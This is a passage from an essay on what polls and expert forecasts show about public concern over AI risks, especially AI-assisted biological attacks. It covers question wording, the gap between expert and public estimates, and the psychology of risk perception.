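| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
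| Guardrails or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

The 78% for guardrails can't be compared directly with the 59% for testing, because voters heard the case against testing but not the case against guardrails. The second row could also be misread as support for a ban. Only 21% still chose a ban when they could have guardrails instead, so at least 42% of the sample preferred a ban only to having no rules. The order of preference, with guardrails first, then a ban, then no regulation, is more informative than any one percentage. Democrats, Republicans and independents all ranked guardrails above both alternatives.

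Both sponsors want more regulation, which probably influenced what they asked and how they worded it. But the finding that people want more regulation does not depend on their polls. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 randomly selected adults, in which 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI and 13% thought it was doing enough. Quinnipiac's summary covers jobs, education, health care and military uses, but not biological weapons. Americans clearly want more rules for AI, but these polls do not show how much of that wish comes from fear of an engineered disease.

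### The survey in which biosecurity came out best

One large survey seems to point the other way. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. According to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, respondents expected AI to do the most good in "biosecurity and pandemic prevention". People with high incomes were more hopeful about this use of AI than others. The post contrasts this optimism with experts' warnings about engineered pandemics.

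The ranking is somewhat uncertain because it comes from the forum post's description of a chart. Seismic's press release doesn't mention biosecurity, and its main message is that people expect AI to worsen almost everything they care about. Seismic wants to mobilise the public over AI, so it had little reason to publicise a hopeful result.

Even if the ranking is right, it is weak evidence about attacks. A comment on the forum suggests that the category combines new biological dangers and help with the next Covid-19, and that most people probably thought of the second. That explanation fits a survey by the Annenberg researchers, described in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, in which 57% of Americans expected AI to benefit medical research, far more than for any other field.

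Seismic later worked with the Swedish think tank Futurion on a survey of 2,013 Swedes, published as Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026) ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse"). Each problem's score was the share of respondents who thought AI would improve matters within five years minus the share who thought AI would worsen them. A problem could therefore score +20 even if 25% of respondents expected AI to make it worse, provided 45% expected an improvement.

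Swedes expected AI to help with health care and to make war and terrorism worse. Anyone asked about "biosecurity and pandemic prevention" could reasonably think of either. Separate questions about preventing natural pandemics and preventing biological attacks might well show that people are hopeful about the first and fearful about the second. Experts who warn about misuse can also expect AI to speed up vaccine research, so the public and the experts may disagree much less than the forum post suggests.

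### The same question for the public and for experts

A fair comparison of expert and public opinion requires putting the same question to both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) makes such a comparison, using answers collected between 19 May and 10 June from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

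The public gave 35%, the median expert 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The public was the least worried of the three, although people often assume that headlines make the public more alarmed about technology than experts are.

None of these is a forecast about biology. When forecasters described what might cause such an event, they most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Deliberate human use of AI as a weapon was in a second tier, with transport accidents. A member of the public could give 35% while thinking mainly of a biological attack, and an expert could give 62% while considering such an attack very unlikely. So the public might be more worried than the experts about biology despite giving a lower overall probability.

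The threshold is also low compared with those in the surveys on epidemics. A factory accident could kill 50 people. The same panel also estimated the chance, by 2050, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses fast. The 62% therefore does not mean that experts consider mass death more likely than not.

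The experts' specialties matter too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier round with the same standing panel, groups its 277 experts into computer scientists, people from industry, economists and think-tank researchers, with no separate category for biologists. These experts may know a lot about how fast AI is improving, but many of them probably have no more expertise in laboratory work than the public does.

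Unclear questions also cause problems in expert surveys. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its launch post for the panel, after readers found an error in how it had reported one result. The question had involved predicting other people's judgements rather than stating one's own.

### How high concern can go with a low probability

In Quinnipiac's poll, 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI. This is compatible with the public's forecast of 35% because one question measures concern and the other measures perceived likelihood. A parent can be very concerned about a child crossing a busy road and still think an accident that day is extremely unlikely.

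Poll results can depend heavily on whether a question says "could" or "will". Suppose 100 people all believe there is a one-in-1,000 chance that AI will help someone build a biological weapon in the next few years. If they answered truthfully, a poll asking whether this could happen would report 100% agreement, and a poll asking whether it will happen would report zero, although nobody's belief had changed.

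Poll answers such as "likely" are hard to convert into probabilities. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) describes a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. One person may use "somewhat likely" for a 15% chance and another for 60%. Respondents may also have had different kinds of attack in mind, from a hacked website to a war.

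In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American adults to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 26% picked a pandemic. This doesn't show that 26% think a pandemic is likely to cause extinction, because someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible can still pick the least implausible cause from a list.

Many respondents have also given the subject little thought. In Quinnipiac's poll, 19% said they knew "hardly anything" about AI, yet 70% of that group were very or somewhat concerned. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* reports that 41% to 45% of people in five European countries gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. When Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 Americans how AI would affect human skills such as problem-solving, 16% to 20% were not sure.

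People without a settled view have to form one from the information in the question. When Gallup asked Americans directly, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons. Support was 53% when it asked them to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first. People could reasonably answer the two questions differently, because the second described a different situation, but the gap shows that a single percentage is weak evidence of what the public thinks. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* advises readers to be cautious because results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

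People can also be sincerely hopeful and fearful about AI at the same time. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so a newspaper could accurately report either majority. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% must have agreed with both.

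People may also say that a risk worries them when asked about it, even if it isn't one of their main concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in the five-country survey ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, although many expressed concern when asked about it directly. AI ranked higher in a newer poll by the research firm Public First. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries placed it among their top concerns for the next five years. The public may have become more worried, but the countries and questions also differed between the two surveys.

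Trippenbach, who works for Seismic, and colleagues also tested which warnings would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw several sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about weapons of mass destruction got a modest response, mostly from older people and Trump voters, and those about human extinction did worst. These results can help campaigners choose messages, but they don't show whether the warnings are true.

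People do mention misuse without much prompting. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that two-thirds of Americans do not trust AI to be safe. When asked to explain in their own words, people mainly mentioned inaccurate information, malicious use and a lack of control. "Malicious use" covers fraud and fake videos as well as weapons, so these answers don't show that people were thinking about biology.

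### What an opinion is evidence of

A poll of 1,000 people can measure public opinion to within about three points, but polling even a million people would not show how large the danger is. Few people have any experience of growing viruses or testing AI models, and most have heard about both from the same news reports, so they are likely to share the same mistakes, which would not average out in a larger sample. Educated members of the public also did far worse than experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

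Public opinion is much better evidence about how much risk is acceptable than about how large the risk is. Suppose a precaution would cut the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people from 0.3% to 0.2%, saving 100 lives a year on average. Suppose it would also slow medical research, leading to 120 more deaths a year. Someone who counts every life equally would reject the precaution. Another person might accept it because 100,000 deaths at once would overwhelm hospitals and perhaps bring down a government, whereas the same number spread over many years would not. These two people can agree on every figure and still disagree about the precaution, and a virologist has no special authority to settle that disagreement.

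The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 40% of the professionals surveyed gave at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least ten million people by 2050. Two officials who both estimate the chance at 5% may still disagree about whether to slow AI development.

Public opinion is also relevant to who should decide. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 62% wanted the federal government to set safety standards for advanced AI and check that companies met them, while 24% preferred companies to do both. People can reasonably want government oversight without knowing what a safety test involves, just as patients who know no pharmacology can reasonably want someone other than the manufacturer to approve a drug.

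That preference is partly a matter of trust, and the public is the best source on whom it trusts. Trippenbach and colleagues found that 42% of people in the five countries thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. A company's assurance about its own model will therefore leave many people unconvinced, which is a practical reason for outside checks, even though the finding doesn't show that developers' claims are false.

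Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (2025) makes the general case that studying public attitudes helps policymakers write rules that reflect people's values. But support for a policy usually reflects both values and factual beliefs. Some of the 59% who back government testing may assume that tests catch every dangerous model, and might change their minds if they learned otherwise. Polls are therefore more reliable evidence of which risks people want protection from than of which protections work.

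Pollsters also have not asked the most useful questions. The AI Policy Institute told voters that testing might slow AI development, but did not say by how much, or how much testing would reduce the danger. It also did not ask about compulsory screening of DNA orders, which many experts support even though they disagree about AI. A better poll would give people a range of expert estimates and a realistic description of the drawbacks, then ask what they would accept.

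### Do experts' numbers carry values too?

This division of labour assumes that experts supply facts and the public supplies values. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot keep the two apart. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we rightly demand more evidence that a drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

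Richard Jeffrey replied three years later that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Each argument applies here to a different kind of claim. When a developer announces that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it has already chosen how sure it needs to be, as Rudner would expect. An expert who gives a 0.3% annual risk, the median estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, is much closer to doing what Jeffrey described.

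Even that 0.3% depends on choices about what to count, such as the death threshold and whether to include accidents. Values can also affect the estimate itself. An expert who would feel responsible for a missed warning may give a higher estimate, and one who depends on open research may give a lower one. Similarly, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic found in *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992) that toxicologists employed in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than academic toxicologists did.

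Experts' values can bias their estimates of risk, but that does not make public opinion evidence of likelihood. Averaging a biased estimate with a poll adds other people's values without removing the error. Better remedies are to recruit experts with different interests, make them state their assumptions and score their forecasts on questions whose answers later become known. The public should have more say earlier, in deciding which harms to ask about and how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

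### What lay people mean by "risk"

Slovic, a psychologist, spent much of his career on a harder challenge to the division. *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes how several groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while a group of experts ranked it 20th.

The experts' rankings largely followed annual deaths, whereas the lay groups were also responding to other qualities. The lay groups rated a hazard as riskier if it was dreaded, hard to control and able to kill many people at once, or if it was new, invisible and poorly understood. Their disagreement with the experts over nuclear power does not seem to come from overestimating its annual deaths, because they gave low figures when researchers asked how many people it killed in an ordinary year.

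An engineered pathogen has nearly all of these qualities, so Slovic's findings suggest that even people who thought it improbable would be greatly concerned about it. The findings also suggest that experts should not dismiss this concern as a mistake about probability. People can reasonably care whether a danger is imposed without consent or could kill a great many at once, and a forecast of annual deaths leaves out both considerations.

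Some of the concern may still be mistaken. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong emotion makes people focus on how terrible an outcome would be and neglect its probability. Dread is a poor reason to pay as much to remove a one-in-a-million risk of a disaster as to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of the same disaster. A pollster could test whether respondents neglect probability by giving half of them one figure and half the other. If both groups wanted equally costly precautions, the poll would measure their dread of the outcome but reveal very little about how much risk they would accept.
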